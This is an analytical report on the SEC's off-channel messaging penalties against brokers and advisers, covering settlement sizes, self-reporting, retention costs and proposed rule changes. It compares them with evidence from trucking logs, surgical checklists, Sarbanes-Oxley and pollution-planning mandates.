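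The August 2024 cases extended to brokers that mainly serve ordinary investors. According to the SEC's *Twenty-Six Firms to Pay More Than $390 Million Combined* (2024), Ameriprise, Edward Jones, LPL and Raymond James each paid $50 million, RBC paid $45 million and BNY Mellon's brokerage units paid $40 million. The smallest penalty was $400,000, for the American arm of the Chinese broker Haitong. In September, Stifel and Invesco each paid $35 million, CIBC paid $12 million and no other firm in that batch paid more than $2 million (SEC, *Eleven Firms to Pay More Than $88 Million Combined*, 2024). The law firm Seward & Kissel (2024) also describes a group of still smaller cases, with penalties from $40,000 to $324,000.

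Most of the firms in the January 2025 batch were investment advisers, including some of the largest private equity companies. According to the SEC's *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million Combined* (2025), the penalties were $12 million for Blackstone, $11 million for KKR, and $8.5 million each for Apollo, Carlyle and TPG. The broker Charles Schwab paid $10 million. The announcement came a week before a new president took office, and White & Case said in *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* that it might be the last of its kind.

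Counting affiliated companies as one, the average settlement fell from about $101 million in September 2022 to about $8 million in January 2025, mostly because the SEC began with the largest brokers. Morgan Lewis, which advises financial firms, found that penalties rose roughly with a firm's size but found no formula for them. The ten banks that were each fined $125 million are unlikely to have lost the same number of messages, so the penalty looks more like a going rate for the largest firms than a measure of what each had done.

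### What the firms agreed to

Companies that settle with the SEC usually neither admit nor deny its findings. In the messaging cases, nearly all the firms had to admit the facts and acknowledge that they had broken the law. The SEC also formally reprimanded the firms, which it calls a censure, and ordered them not to break the rules again.

Most firms also had to hire an independent compliance consultant to review their policies on keeping messages from personal devices and how they deal with employees who ignore those policies. Morgan Lewis says these engagements last several years and add significantly to the cost of a settlement. The review of how a firm handles violators is probably the more useful part, since JPMorgan's problem was that senior staff ignored its written policies.

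Firms that reported themselves generally paid less. In the August 2024 batch, Truist paid $5.5 million, Cetera $4.5 million and Hilltop $1.6 million after reporting themselves, while four other brokers paid $50 million each. In the next two batches, Canaccord, Regions and PJT Partners also reported themselves and paid between $600,000 and $1.25 million. The SEC says reporting made these penalties significantly lower, but it did not publish what it would otherwise have charged. Firm size explains some of the difference. Haitong got no credit for reporting itself, yet it paid less than any of these six.

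Kaplow and Shavell's condition for self-reporting helps explain why a firm might come forward. Confessing must cost no more than the expected penalty for staying silent. Suppose a firm expects to pay $10 million if the SEC finds its missing messages and $600,000 if it confesses. Confessing is cheaper if the firm thinks the SEC has more than a 6% chance of finding them. Before the sweep, that chance was probably very small for a firm that nobody was investigating. Once the SEC began asking firms to check samples of phones, many firms would have thought the chance was higher than 6%.

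The true threshold was higher, because a firm that stays silent and escapes notice also avoids legal and consulting fees. Morgan Lewis warned clients that reporting themselves would almost certainly lead to an investigation and a public order, and that they could not know the size of the discount beforehand.

### Two firms that paid nothing

In September 2024 the SEC settled with two firms that had reported themselves, on consecutive days, without imposing a penalty on either. One was Atom Investors, an investment adviser in Austin, Texas, that managed about $1.7 billion. According to *In the Matter of Atom Investors LP* (2024), the SEC subpoenaed Atom in 2021 for documents about another company it was investigating. While collecting them, Atom discovered that its staff, including senior people, had been texting on their own phones since at least May 2018. Some of the texts concerned investment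 recommendations and trades, and Atom had not kept all of them.

Atom promptly told the SEC, changed its compliance program and brought in outside lawyers to train its staff. It also helped with the original investigation by matching the other company's orders to records of the trades that followed. The SEC found that the missing texts had limited its ability to investigate the other company. Even so, Atom paid nothing and did not have to hire a consultant. It was the only firm in the sweep up to that point to settle without admitting anything.

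Qatalyst Partners, a San Francisco broker, had tried much harder to follow the rules. As early as 2008 it told staff not to use unapproved channels, and it trained them on this at least once a year. In 2017 it gave them a way to send texts that the firm could archive, and in 2020 it began requiring everyone to have a company phone. Compliance staff read random samples of archived messages. Between 2012 and 2023 the firm censured and fined at least 17 people, at all levels of seniority, for breaking its messaging rules.

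After seeing the SEC's cases against other firms, Qatalyst investigated itself. It found that a few staff, including senior leaders, had still been sending business messages off-channel, and reported this to the SEC in March 2024. The SEC concluded that Qatalyst had broken the rule and failed to supervise its staff, because its monitoring was not enough to ensure that people were "always" following its policies. The SEC waived the penalty and did not require a consultant, but Qatalyst had to admit the violation.

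Qatalyst's case shows that the brokers' rule comes close to strict liability in practice. The firm's sixteen years of effort reduced its penalty to zero, but the SEC still found a violation. The two commissioners who complained about the rule's clarity also objected to this, arguing that well-intentioned firms could face repeated enforcement.

Atom got milder terms than Qatalyst, which is odd because the SEC found that Atom had hampered an investigation and made no such finding about Qatalyst. Morgan Lewis noted that the SEC did not explain in Atom's order why the firm avoided an admission and a consultant. The most likely reason is that Atom helped the SEC with a case against another party, which Qatalyst had no opportunity to do. Other firms deciding whether to confess could not count on having similar help to offer.

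### Adding up the totals

Published totals for the campaign differ by more than a billion dollars. The SEC counts 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022, which began in October 2021, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The eight announcements in the table add up to about $2.23 billion, and smaller cases and rounding account for the rest. The table lists 104 firms, more than the SEC's 95 actions, probably because one order can cover several affiliated companies. Morgan Lewis had similarly counted more than 80 SEC orders covering more than 100 companies by October 2024.

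The larger figure, nearly $3.6 billion, is a combined total of SEC and CFTC penalties from Compliance Week, a trade publication. Subtracting the SEC's $2.3 billion leaves about $1.3 billion for the CFTC, an approximate figure because Compliance Week added up the penalties while regulators were still bringing new cases.

The known CFTC settlements are consistent with that remainder. JPMorgan paid the CFTC $75 million, and the September 2022 firms paid it more than $710 million, as Reed Smith's *SEC and CFTC Charge Several Firms with Recordkeeping Failures* reports. That leaves roughly half a billion dollars for the CFTC's other cases, which included settlements with Wells Fargo, BNP Paribas, Société Générale and Bank of Montreal in 2023, and with Toronto-Dominion, Truist and Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce in 2024.

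A large share of the $3.6 billion therefore comes from banks that paid two agencies for related conduct. About half of the $3.6 billion comes from September 27, 2022, when the two agencies together announced more than $1.8 billion in penalties. Neither total measures how many messages went missing or how serious they were.

### Why the cases were easy to bring

To prove a violation of the brokers' rule, the SEC needs to show that a message concerned the firm's business and that the firm did not keep it. If a trader's phone holds a text to a client about a bond price and the firm's archive has no copy, that proves the violation. The SEC doesn't need to find out why the trader sent a text instead of an email, or whether the price was fair.

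The SEC's orders call the violations willful, but under the court decision they cite, that means only that the person "knows what he is doing". The trader does not have to know about the rule or want to break it. In a fraud case, by contrast, investigators generally have to show that someone deceived another person intentionally or at least recklessly. The SEC says that fraud cases often take two years or more to show results. In the messaging sweep, it charged 16 firms on one day, about a year after it began looking.

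The firms also did much of the investigative work themselves by collecting messages from their employees' phones. A sample was enough, because even a handful of unsaved messages establishes the violation. Once the SEC had settled with JPMorgan, it could ask the next bank the same questions. A bank that suspected its own traders were texting had little reason to contest the charge in court.

The supervision charge was less automatic, since the law requires a broker only to supervise its staff reasonably. A firm could in theory defend itself by showing that it had good controls, but that was hard to argue when its own supervisors had sent off-channel texts, as the SEC found at many firms. In the September 2024 batch, the SEC brought the supervision charge against 11 of the 12 firms.

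The SEC never had to prove what the missing messages would have revealed. The evidence that they mattered is strongest for JPMorgan, which acknowledged that investigators had lost evidence, and for Atom, where the SEC tied the gap to a particular investigation. For the 16 firms charged in September 2022, the SEC concluded only that the failures had "likely" deprived it of messages in various investigations, and in August 2023 it made that claim about only some of the firms it charged. The SEC's current leadership, which has turned away from these cases, says the agency identified no direct harm to investors in them.

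## Did the messaging penalties change what financial firms do?

Financial firms now store very large numbers of messages, and some spend millions of dollars a year on it. Much of the published detail comes from the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade body for American brokers, investment banks and asset managers. SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026), a letter to the SEC, gives the results of a survey of brokers and a survey of investment advisers.

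SIFMA wants the SEC to loosen its rules, so it had a reason to look for high costs. It describes the surveys as small and informal and doesn't say how many firms answered. One of its main findings is that 44% of firms had not deleted messages they knew they could delete. As few as nine firms could produce that percentage, if four said yes. The respondents did range from fewer than 500 employees to more than 20,000.

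### What firms now keep

Large brokers reported keeping as many as 28 million messages on a typical weekday. Several smaller ones reported from hundreds of thousands to more than a million. One investment adviser keeps about 8 million emails a day.

Brokers' annual storage bills ranged from $80,000 to about $37 million. Firms used from three to more than 50 outside vendors to capture email, texts, chat and video-call messages. Smaller firms spent about 2,000 staff hours a year on keeping messages, the work of roughly one full-time employee. One large firm spent 42,320 hours, the work of about two dozen people.

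SIFMA's claim that large firms keep "over 1 trillion" messages a year is mistaken. A firm that keeps 28 million messages each weekday keeps about 7 billion a year and would need more than 140 years to reach a trillion.

The SEC's cost estimate is far lower than SIFMA's. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2025), a notice about the burden of the brokers' rule, estimates that an average broker spends about $5,000 a year storing all the records the rule covers, plus 254 hours of staff time a year on the rule's general preservation duties.

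The SEC's average includes many tiny firms, which explains some of the gap but can't explain all of it. The SEC's storage estimate for all 3,298 brokers comes to $16.5 million, less than half of what one firm told SIFMA it spends. Either that firm stores a great deal that the rule doesn't require, or the SEC's estimate is much too low, and probably both. The notice also gives a total labor cost of $699 million, but that figure is based on more than twice as many hours as the notice reports elsewhere, and even those hours don't multiply out to $699 million.

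The survey also has a more basic weakness as evidence about the penalties, which is that SIFMA gives no figures from before 2021. Most of the 28 million messages are probably emails and chats on company systems, which firms already had to archive. The penalties were about texts on private phones, which SIFMA doesn't count separately. The most relevant evidence it gives is that several firms had hired more people in the last few years specifically to handle message retention.

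### Why firms keep what they could delete

The penalties make it sensible for firms to keep messages they don't need. Suppose storage costs half a cent per message, roughly what a firm would pay if it kept 7 billion messages a year for $37 million. Deleting a billion unneeded messages would then save $5 million. If deleting the wrong ones could lead to a $125 million penalty, deletion is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of that penalty by less than four percentage points. A compliance officer would find that hard to guarantee because the brokers' rule does not define "business as such".

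SIFMA argues that this over-retention takes money from supervision, surveillance and training. The multitask problem makes that plausible, but the survey doesn't show what firms spend on those activities or whether that spending has fallen.

SIFMA also says that regulators must search through more low-value data. This objection seems weaker when an investigator already has a name and a date, because a computer can search 7 billion messages almost as easily as 1 billion. It is stronger for a firm's own supervisors, who must choose which messages to read without knowing what they are looking for.

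A larger archive also gives hackers more to steal. This is one of the main concerns in *Investment Adviser Recordkeeping Requirements* (2026), a letter to the SEC from the Investment Adviser Association and the Investment Company Institute, trade bodies for advisers and investment funds.

### Did employees stop texting?

A firm's archive can grow while its bankers continue to text clients from their own phones. But some firms did at least start looking for the problem. Qatalyst, the San Francisco broker that reported itself and paid nothing, investigated its own staff because it saw the SEC enforcing a records rule against other firms.

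The firms that settled had to do more. *SEC Off-Channel Communications Settlements*, by Cook and Ruppert, describes the consequences for 77 brokers that settled between 2021 and 2024. Both are executives at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that supervises American brokers under the SEC's oversight.

Each broker had to adopt the recommendations of the consultant it hired. The consultant returned after a year to check progress, and the firm's own auditors did a separate review. The settlements also disqualified each broker from FINRA membership unless it applied to stay and accepted a plan for closer supervision. FINRA normally handled fewer than five such applications a year.

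These changes reach the third step of the ladder, because people organized their work differently. But the brokers made them under orders, so the changes are weak evidence about the roughly 3,200 brokers that did not settle. They also don't show whether bankers at the 77 firms texted less. FINRA has read consultants' reports and examined some of the firms, but Cook and Ruppert don't say what it found about texting.

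In October 2024, Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC during most of the campaign, said the agency had found hundreds of people at dozens of firms "blowing right past" their firms' rules (ThinkAdvisor, 2025). That shows how common these violations were when the SEC investigated, but not how common they were after the firms settled.

More recent evidence comes mainly from FINRA's routine examinations of brokers. Sullivan (2026), in *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not*, writes that examiners still find firms that fail to keep electronic messages or to detect business conducted on unapproved platforms. Advisor Perspectives (2026) counts more than 50 references to recordkeeping lapses in FINRA's latest oversight report. That count doesn't show what share of firms had a problem or whether that share is rising.

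The Advisor Perspectives article also appears to come from a company that sells message-archiving software and so benefits when compliance officers are worried. The same caution applies to a vendor's survey of how many employees still text clients. An anonymous annual survey by someone with nothing to sell would be more useful.

The penalties fall mostly on firms, while employees and their clients benefit from the convenience of texting. SIFMA says that firms have to communicate on the channels their customers use. Qatalyst gave staff an archived way to text and fined those who broke the rules. When it reported itself, only a few people were still texting off-channel, whereas the practice at JPMorgan was firm-wide. Qatalyst is much smaller, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a determined firm can make off-channel texting uncommon without eliminating it.

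### Did misconduct fall?

Missing messages are a concern mainly because they might conceal fraud or market manipulation. Neither the SEC's April 2026 statement on its enforcement results nor SIFMA's survey letter cites a study comparing misconduct at firms that paid penalties and at similar firms that did not.

Such a study would need a measure of misconduct that doesn't depend on the archives. Better archives help regulators catch people, so the number of cases could rise even if behavior improved, just as better police recording raised crime counts in England and Wales. Researchers could avoid this problem by using trading data, for example by counting suspiciously well-timed trades before takeover announcements.

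Because the SEC charged firms in batches, researchers could compare brokers charged early with similar brokers charged later. Suppose the number of suspicious trades per 100,000 fell from 10 to 7 at brokers charged in September 2022, and from 9 to 8 at similar brokers that the SEC didn't charge until August 2024. The estimated effect of the penalties would be the difference between the two declines, or two fewer suspicious trades per 100,000. This would probably be an underestimate, because the late group had also read about JPMorgan's penalty and may have improved for that reason. The SEC also began with the largest brokers, so it would be difficult to find similar firms in the late group.

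The SEC accidentally created a cleaner comparison by giving some brokers lighter terms. According to Cook and Ruppert, the brokers that settled in January 2025 had committed very similar violations to those that settled earlier, but most didn't have to hire consultants or report disciplined employees to the SEC. None had to reapply for FINRA membership. FINRA could estimate whether the tougher terms reduced off-channel texting by examining samples of phones at both groups. Because only a few brokers settled in January 2025, it could detect only a large difference, and the comparison wouldn't show whether fraud fell.

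To test the claim that missing records slow investigators down, the SEC could also compare how long its investigations took before and after firms began archiving texts.

### The argument over harm

Without such a study, people have argued about what the missing messages might have contained. In October 2024 Gensler defended the campaign by saying books and records are "really important to control the risk in your firms," according to ThinkAdvisor (2025). The enforcement staff argued that missing messages deprive investigators of evidence, and JPMorgan's admission that the SEC had lost evidence supports this.

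By April 2026 the SEC, under new leadership, had reached almost the opposite conclusion. In a statement published on CLS Blue Sky Blog, the agency said its 95 messaging cases "identified no direct investor harm" and "produced no investor benefit or protection." It also accused the previous leadership of misreading the securities laws and putting the number of cases ahead of investor protection.

The finding of no direct harm is partly a result of how the SEC built the cases, which gave it little reason to look for an injured client. Defenders of the cases can also reply that missing records would hide harm. If a trader arranged a fraud on WhatsApp and the bank kept no copy, the fraud might never appear in the SEC's files.

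That reply is correct, but it doesn't show any harm. The files would look much the same whether such frauds were common or never happened.

The recovered messages give some evidence of what employees used off-channel texts for, because firms collected samples from employees' phones and people read them. SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025) summarizes a 2024 objection by Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda that the cases had revealed only violations of the retention rules and other administrative breaches. If a large share of off-channel texts had concealed fraud, the samples would probably have exposed some of it.

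If a bank's lawyers read 3,000 randomly chosen texts and found no wrongdoing, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one text in 1,000 involved any. But a bank with a million such texts could still have several hundred bad ones. A banker planning a fraud would also be more likely than others to delete the messages, which would keep them out of the sample. Most of the off-channel texts were therefore probably harmless, and if the penalties protected investors, they did so by exposing or deterring a few serious cases.

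The SEC's statement does not support its claim that the cases produced no benefit, because it includes no evidence of what traders would have done if the agency had brought no cases.

Paul Atkins, who became SEC chairman in 2025, has also argued that recordkeeping cases used more resources than any harm to investors justified. The agency filed 456 enforcement actions in total in fiscal year 2025. At that rate, the 95 messaging actions would make up about 5% of its cases over four fiscal years. They probably took less than 5% of staff time, because they were relatively easy to prove. Atkins has a stronger argument about the size of the penalties, which gave these cases far more prominence than their share of the work.

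### Does the rule demand perfection?

Peirce and Uyeda's other objection was that the SEC held firms strictly liable even when they had made good-faith efforts to prevent off-channel messaging. If a firm has 5,000 employees and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of sending a client an off-channel business text in a given year, the chance that none of them does is less than 1%. Under a rule without exceptions, the firm will almost certainly break the law every year, however well it trains its staff.

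The SEC can find a violation and still take the firm's effort into account when it sets the penalty. SIFMA says the enforcement staff gave no credit for good-faith efforts, but Qatalyst paid no penalty. The Investment Adviser Association and Investment Company Institute make a similar mistake when they cite Qatalyst's precautions as an example of robust measures while complaining of "vastly out-of-proportion penalties."

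The objection is stronger if it is about predictability. Qatalyst could not have known in advance that its penalty would be zero, and it still had to admit publicly to breaking the law. A firm deciding how much to spend on compliance can't tell from the rule what it will get in return.

### Old settlements and new rules

Sixteen firms that had settled earlier asked the SEC to change their settlements to match the lighter terms of January 2025, and in April 2025 it refused. According to ThinkAdvisor (2025), the SEC said it would have no basis for changing the old orders even if firms that settled later had received better deals.

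On June 26, 2025, the SEC refused a request from a second group, which had settled in September 2023 and February 2024. The SEC's enforcement staff had opposed that request too, according to an NYU summary. Commissioner Peirce dissented, according to Simpson Thacher (2025).

The second group included Perella Weinberg, an investment bank that had reported its own violations in 2023. Apart from the penalty, its obligations ended up heavier than those of most brokers that settled in 2025. Firms deciding whether to come forward in a future sweep may conclude that they are better off waiting.

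In response, FINRA intended to loosen its supervision plans for the earlier firms, so that they would mainly have to complete what the SEC had already ordered. Cook and Ruppert said FINRA would keep examining brokers' recordkeeping and wanted to discuss how the rules should adapt to new technology.

The industry has asked for much larger changes. In its October 2025 letter, SIFMA proposed that brokers keep only messages that relate substantively to their securities business, and that the SEC drop the phrase "business as such." Emoji reactions, logistical messages, AI-generated meeting summaries and anything employees type into AI tools would be exempt. Advisers would have to keep messages for three years instead of five. The proposal would not change firms' duty to supervise their employees.

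Some of these changes would remove little of value, since few investigations depend on a thumbs-up or a message about running late. But another proposal would exempt internal messages between two people. SIFMA's respondents estimated that exempting these messages, along with automated ones, would remove 10% to 45% of their communications from the rules. Two traders planning to mislead a client would probably write to each other privately, so the exemption would cover some of the messages an investigator would most want to see.

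SIFMA also asks for a safe harbor. Under its proposed wording, a broker would not violate the communications rule if it had "established and maintained" reasonably designed policies for keeping messages. Failing to keep some messages would not create a presumption that the policies were inadequate.

JPMorgan's case shows the danger in this wording. Its managers were breaking the messaging policies they were supposed to enforce, yet its lawyers could have argued that the safe harbor applied because the policies themselves were reasonable. The SEC could still have charged the bank with failing to supervise its staff, but it would have lost the simpler of its two charges. This kind of safe harbor rewards symbolic compliance unless it also depends on what the firm does to enforce its policies.

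The adviser and fund groups also want a safe harbor, and they point to a better model, an existing provision of the Investment Advisers Act. It protects a firm from a charge of failing to supervise only if the firm carried out its procedures and had no reasonable cause to think people were ignoring them. Qatalyst might have met that test before it discovered its violations, but JPMorgan clearly would not have.

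The SEC's 2026 agenda includes proposals to change both the brokers' and the advisers' rules, and the agency labeled both "deregulatory." Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* interprets the label as a sign that the SEC intends to narrow the rules. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026), both proposals were due in October, and the brokers' proposal would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such."

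Neither proposal appeared to be out by early December. The delay may not mean much, because the SEC also missed its October target for an executive pay proposal, which it issued in mid-November (Law360, *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*).

### Did firms relax when the cases stopped?

After its January 2025 batch of messaging cases, the SEC announced no new batch through the end of June. If the chance of a penalty kept firms careful, Becker's formula predicts that they became less careful afterward.

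An article in Corporate Compliance Insights says many brokers concluded that "the pressure is off." The archiving vendor MirrorWeb also published it on its blog. The passage offers no data, and a vendor has an interest in telling customers that their competitors are complacent.

SIFMA's survey suggests the opposite, at least for archives. It came out 16 months after the SEC's last large batch of cases, and firms were still storing messages they didn't need and paying dozens of vendors. They had reason to be cautious, because the rules had not changed, FINRA was still examining brokers, and a future SEC could start bringing cases again. Lawyers at Eversheds Sutherland warned in 2025 that both regulators might still bring cases, according to ThinkAdvisor.

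Archiving software also needs little attention once installed. Checking employees' phones and disciplining senior bankers take continuing effort and make people unhappy, so those practices are the most likely to fade first. The decline would be hard to see in a firm's archive, which would keep filling with emails. FINRA could look for it by comparing phone samples from the same firms before and after January 2025.

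## What happened when other industries had to keep records?

Other documentation mandates provide better evidence than the messaging cases because they took effect on a fixed date or exempted some firms. Researchers have studied the effects of truck drivers' logs, surgical checklists, companies' financial controls, plans to cut pollution and banks' reports of suspicious customers. Some of these mandates clearly changed behavior, but the changes did not always improve safety.

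### Truck drivers' electronic logs

American truck drivers must rest after a limited number of hours of driving, and they must log their hours so that inspectors can check. Paper logs were easy to falsify. On December 18, 2017, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, began requiring nearly all drivers to use an electronic logging device instead. The rule changed how drivers recorded their hours but not how long they could drive. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

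Inspectors check the logs at the roadside. *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) analyzes four million of these inspections and every federally recorded crash from January 2017 to September 2018. Many of the largest trucking companies had installed electronic logging devices years earlier, so the mandate barely affected them, and the paper uses eight of these companies as a control group. Small carriers had mostly waited until the law required the devices. Any change that appeared at small carriers but not at the eight companies was therefore probably due to the mandate.

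Drivers did follow the hours rules more closely. Carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations after the mandate. The same researchers reported early results in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*. Inspectors found an intentional violation, such as a false log, in 10.6% of inspections of independent drivers before the mandate, 8.0% while the agency enforced the rule lightly, and 6.0% after April 1, 2018, when it raised the penalties for driving without a device. The researchers suggest that violations persisted because inspectors stop any one driver so rarely that cheating can still be worthwhile.

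Crashes did not fall. Independent drivers had 11.6% more crashes per week in 2018 than in the same months of 2017, while the large carriers had slightly fewer. After adjusting for freight volumes and the number of carriers, the researchers concluded that small carriers' crash record had not improved relative to the large carriers' and may have worsened.

The most likely reason is that drivers sped up, since most of them earn more when they cover more miles. A driver who used to break the rules by driving 720 miles in 12 hours, at 60 miles per hour, would have to average about 65 to cover the same distance in the legal limit of 11. Violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26% at single-truck carriers. This is the multitask problem, because the devices measured hours but not the speed that drivers used to make up lost time. The change may also have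 made driving less safe overall, because research links fatal truck crashes more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue, according to the University of Arkansas summary.

In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, an industry analyst disputed the finding on speeding. The analyst compared the eight months before April 1, 2018 with the eight months after and found that speeding violations fell dramatically across the industry. One explanation is that many logging systems also report a truck's speed to the company's office, so drivers slow down. That makes sense for company drivers but not for independent drivers, who have no office monitoring them. The mandate was also already in force for more than three months of the analyst's earlier period. The analyst did not dispute the findings on crashes.

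The study's main weakness is that its data end less than nine months after the mandate began. Small carriers also differ from the eight large ones in many ways, and the strong freight market of 2018 may have affected the two groups differently. Still, the mandate was meant to reduce crashes, and the best available evidence does not show any reduction.

Some carriers also falsified the electronic logs. In December 2022 a truck hit a slow-moving bus in Virginia and killed three people. The truck's driver was fatigued after driving too long, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Rear-End Collision between Combination Vehicle and Medium-Size Bus*. The carrier, Triton Logistics, had created fictitious drivers in its logging system so that real ones could keep driving. The device recorded the truck's movements, but Triton controlled the names attached to them. The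 NTSB recommended that the devices record who changes the list of drivers and when.

Manufacturers had been allowed to certify their own electronic logging devices since 2016. In December 2025 the FMCSA announced that it would start vetting them, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*. The agency removed 38 devices from its approved list in 2025, over 80% more than the year before, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026). There may have been more bad devices, or the agency may have been watching more closely. Inspectors also find false logs by comparing them with records made outside the device. In one example, a fuel receipt showed a driver in Fargo, North Dakota, when the log showed the truck in Santa Fe, New Mexico.

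### Surgical checklists

In the trucking case, inspectors who worked for the government checked the records. In Ontario, hospitals reported on themselves.

The World Health Organization developed a 19-item checklist that a surgical team goes through aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and whether the patient has received antibiotics within the past hour. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes a test of the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 after. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%.

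Along with the form, each hospital had a local researcher leading the project and a full-time data collector with no clinical duties. The team trained staff with lectures, written materials or direct guidance, and the lead researchers visited every site. The share of patients who received all six safety steps the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%, so staff were working differently.

But the study had no control group, so any other improvements at those hospitals would make the checklist look more effective. Staff may also have been more careful because they knew researchers were studying them. In the hospitals in high-income countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

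Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist anyway. Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report, from July 2010, the percentage of operations in which they used it, and published each hospital's figure. This got hospitals to adopt it quickly. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied 101 hospitals, 37 of which started using a checklist in April 2010.

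Urbach and colleagues compared about 216,000 operations from the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted the checklist. The death rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was 0.71% before and 0.65% after. The complication rate was 3.86% before and 3.82% after. Neither change was statistically significant, and no hospital had a significant change in its death rate.

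The headlines about this study could mislead, because a fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% would mean about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 operations in the second period. The results are consistent with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. The study therefore rules out the halving of deaths that the first study suggested, but not a smaller, worthwhile benefit. Also, about 60% of Ontario's operations were day surgery, which is rarely fatal, compared with less than 10% in the eight-hospital study.

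Reported compliance across Ontario was 92% in the first quarter of reporting and never below 98% afterward. Almost all of the 97 large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% in the first half of 2013. A designated coordinator at each hospital, often a nurse in the operating room, decided whether the team had completed the checklist. The coordinator was judging colleagues, sometimes including senior surgeons, and the ministry published the results.

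Other evidence suggests that these figures were too high. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. A study of Colorado hospitals, *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, found that use of the checklist was incomplete and varied by surgical specialty. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted that hospitals had reached 100% compliance, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

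Better compliance might have saved lives if the teams were just ticking boxes. In the Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose teams completed the whole checklist and did not fall among the rest. But teams tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die, so the comparison is unfair. Urbach and colleagues made this point in reply to their critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). They added that few people had considered the simpler explanation that the early studies had exaggerated the checklist's benefits. Many items on the list, such as monitoring the patient's oxygen, had been standard in North America for decades.

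*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a later review of 25 studies, found that outcomes improved in some places and not in others. Urbach and colleagues observed that, apart from the WHO study, the studies with large effects involved either extensive team training alongside the checklist or a much longer checklist covering the whole hospital stay. Ontario required neither, though its hospitals did run some kind of introduction, usually an educational program.

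### Financial controls under Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires a public company's managers to assess and report on its internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate. One control might bar the person who approves a payment from also recording it. An outside auditor must give its own opinion on whether the controls work. In practice, companies have to document their controls in detail, since an auditor can't test a procedure that nobody has written down.

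Small companies got more time to comply, which gave researchers a comparison. *The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compares companies just above and just below the cutoff for delaying, which was $75 million in shares held by outside investors. Companies that close to the cutoff are much alike, so a difference between them after the rule took effect is probably due to the rule. Foreign companies below $700 million could delay only the auditor's opinion, which helps separate the effect of the auditor from the effect of the managers' own report.

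Iliev found that section 404 made companies report earnings more conservatively. For example, a company unsure whether a customer would pay a $2 million bill would be more likely to wait before counting the money as income. The rule therefore changed managers' decisions, but it did not necessarily make accounts more accurate, because a company can also understate its profits.

The rule also imposed costs, and on balance it reduced the market value of small companies. Compliance is a heavier burden for them because much of the work is the same at any size. If it costs $500,000 a year, that is about 0.7% of the value of a $75 million company and 0.005% of a $10 billion one. Market value reflects only shareholders' gains and losses, so it leaves out benefits to lenders, employees and investors in other companies who trust the market more.

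Companies could influence whether the rule applied to them. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* found that some firms near the cut-off temporarily pushed down their market value in the quarters when regulators measured it, partly by reporting weaker earnings to dampen the share price. This weakens comparisons across the cut-off, because the exempt group includes firms that were trying to avoid scrutiny. It also makes the finding about conservative accounts harder to interpret, because a company can report lower earnings to escape the rule as well as to comply with it.

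The evidence on larger companies is weaker still, because they all had to comply at about the same time. *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of the research, concluded that financial reporting appeared to have improved since the law, but that studies had not convincingly shown that the law was the cause. It also found the research inconclusive on whether the law did more good than harm.

### Plans to reduce pollution

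Several American states have planning laws for toxic chemicals like the one in Massachusetts, which doesn't require factories to carry out their plans. If a documentation mandate can work through planning alone, the effect should be visible in these states.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared manufacturing plants that were subject to planning requirements with plants that were not. The plants that had to plan reduced their total releases of toxic chemicals by more. They were also more likely to practice source reduction, which means using less of a chemical instead of treating the waste afterward. Of the five mandates, this one has the best evidence that a paperwork duty reduced something close to the harm itself.

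A second study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, supports the finding. It followed individual plants in states that adopted their programs at different times. States that pass planning laws may also have stricter environmental rules in general, so a simple comparison between states could mislead. If releases fall shortly after each state's law takes effect, in different years, the law is a more convincing explanation than a national trend. The study found strong evidence that such programs can affect pollution, including evidence that a 1990 federal pollution-prevention law had a significant effect on toxic releases.

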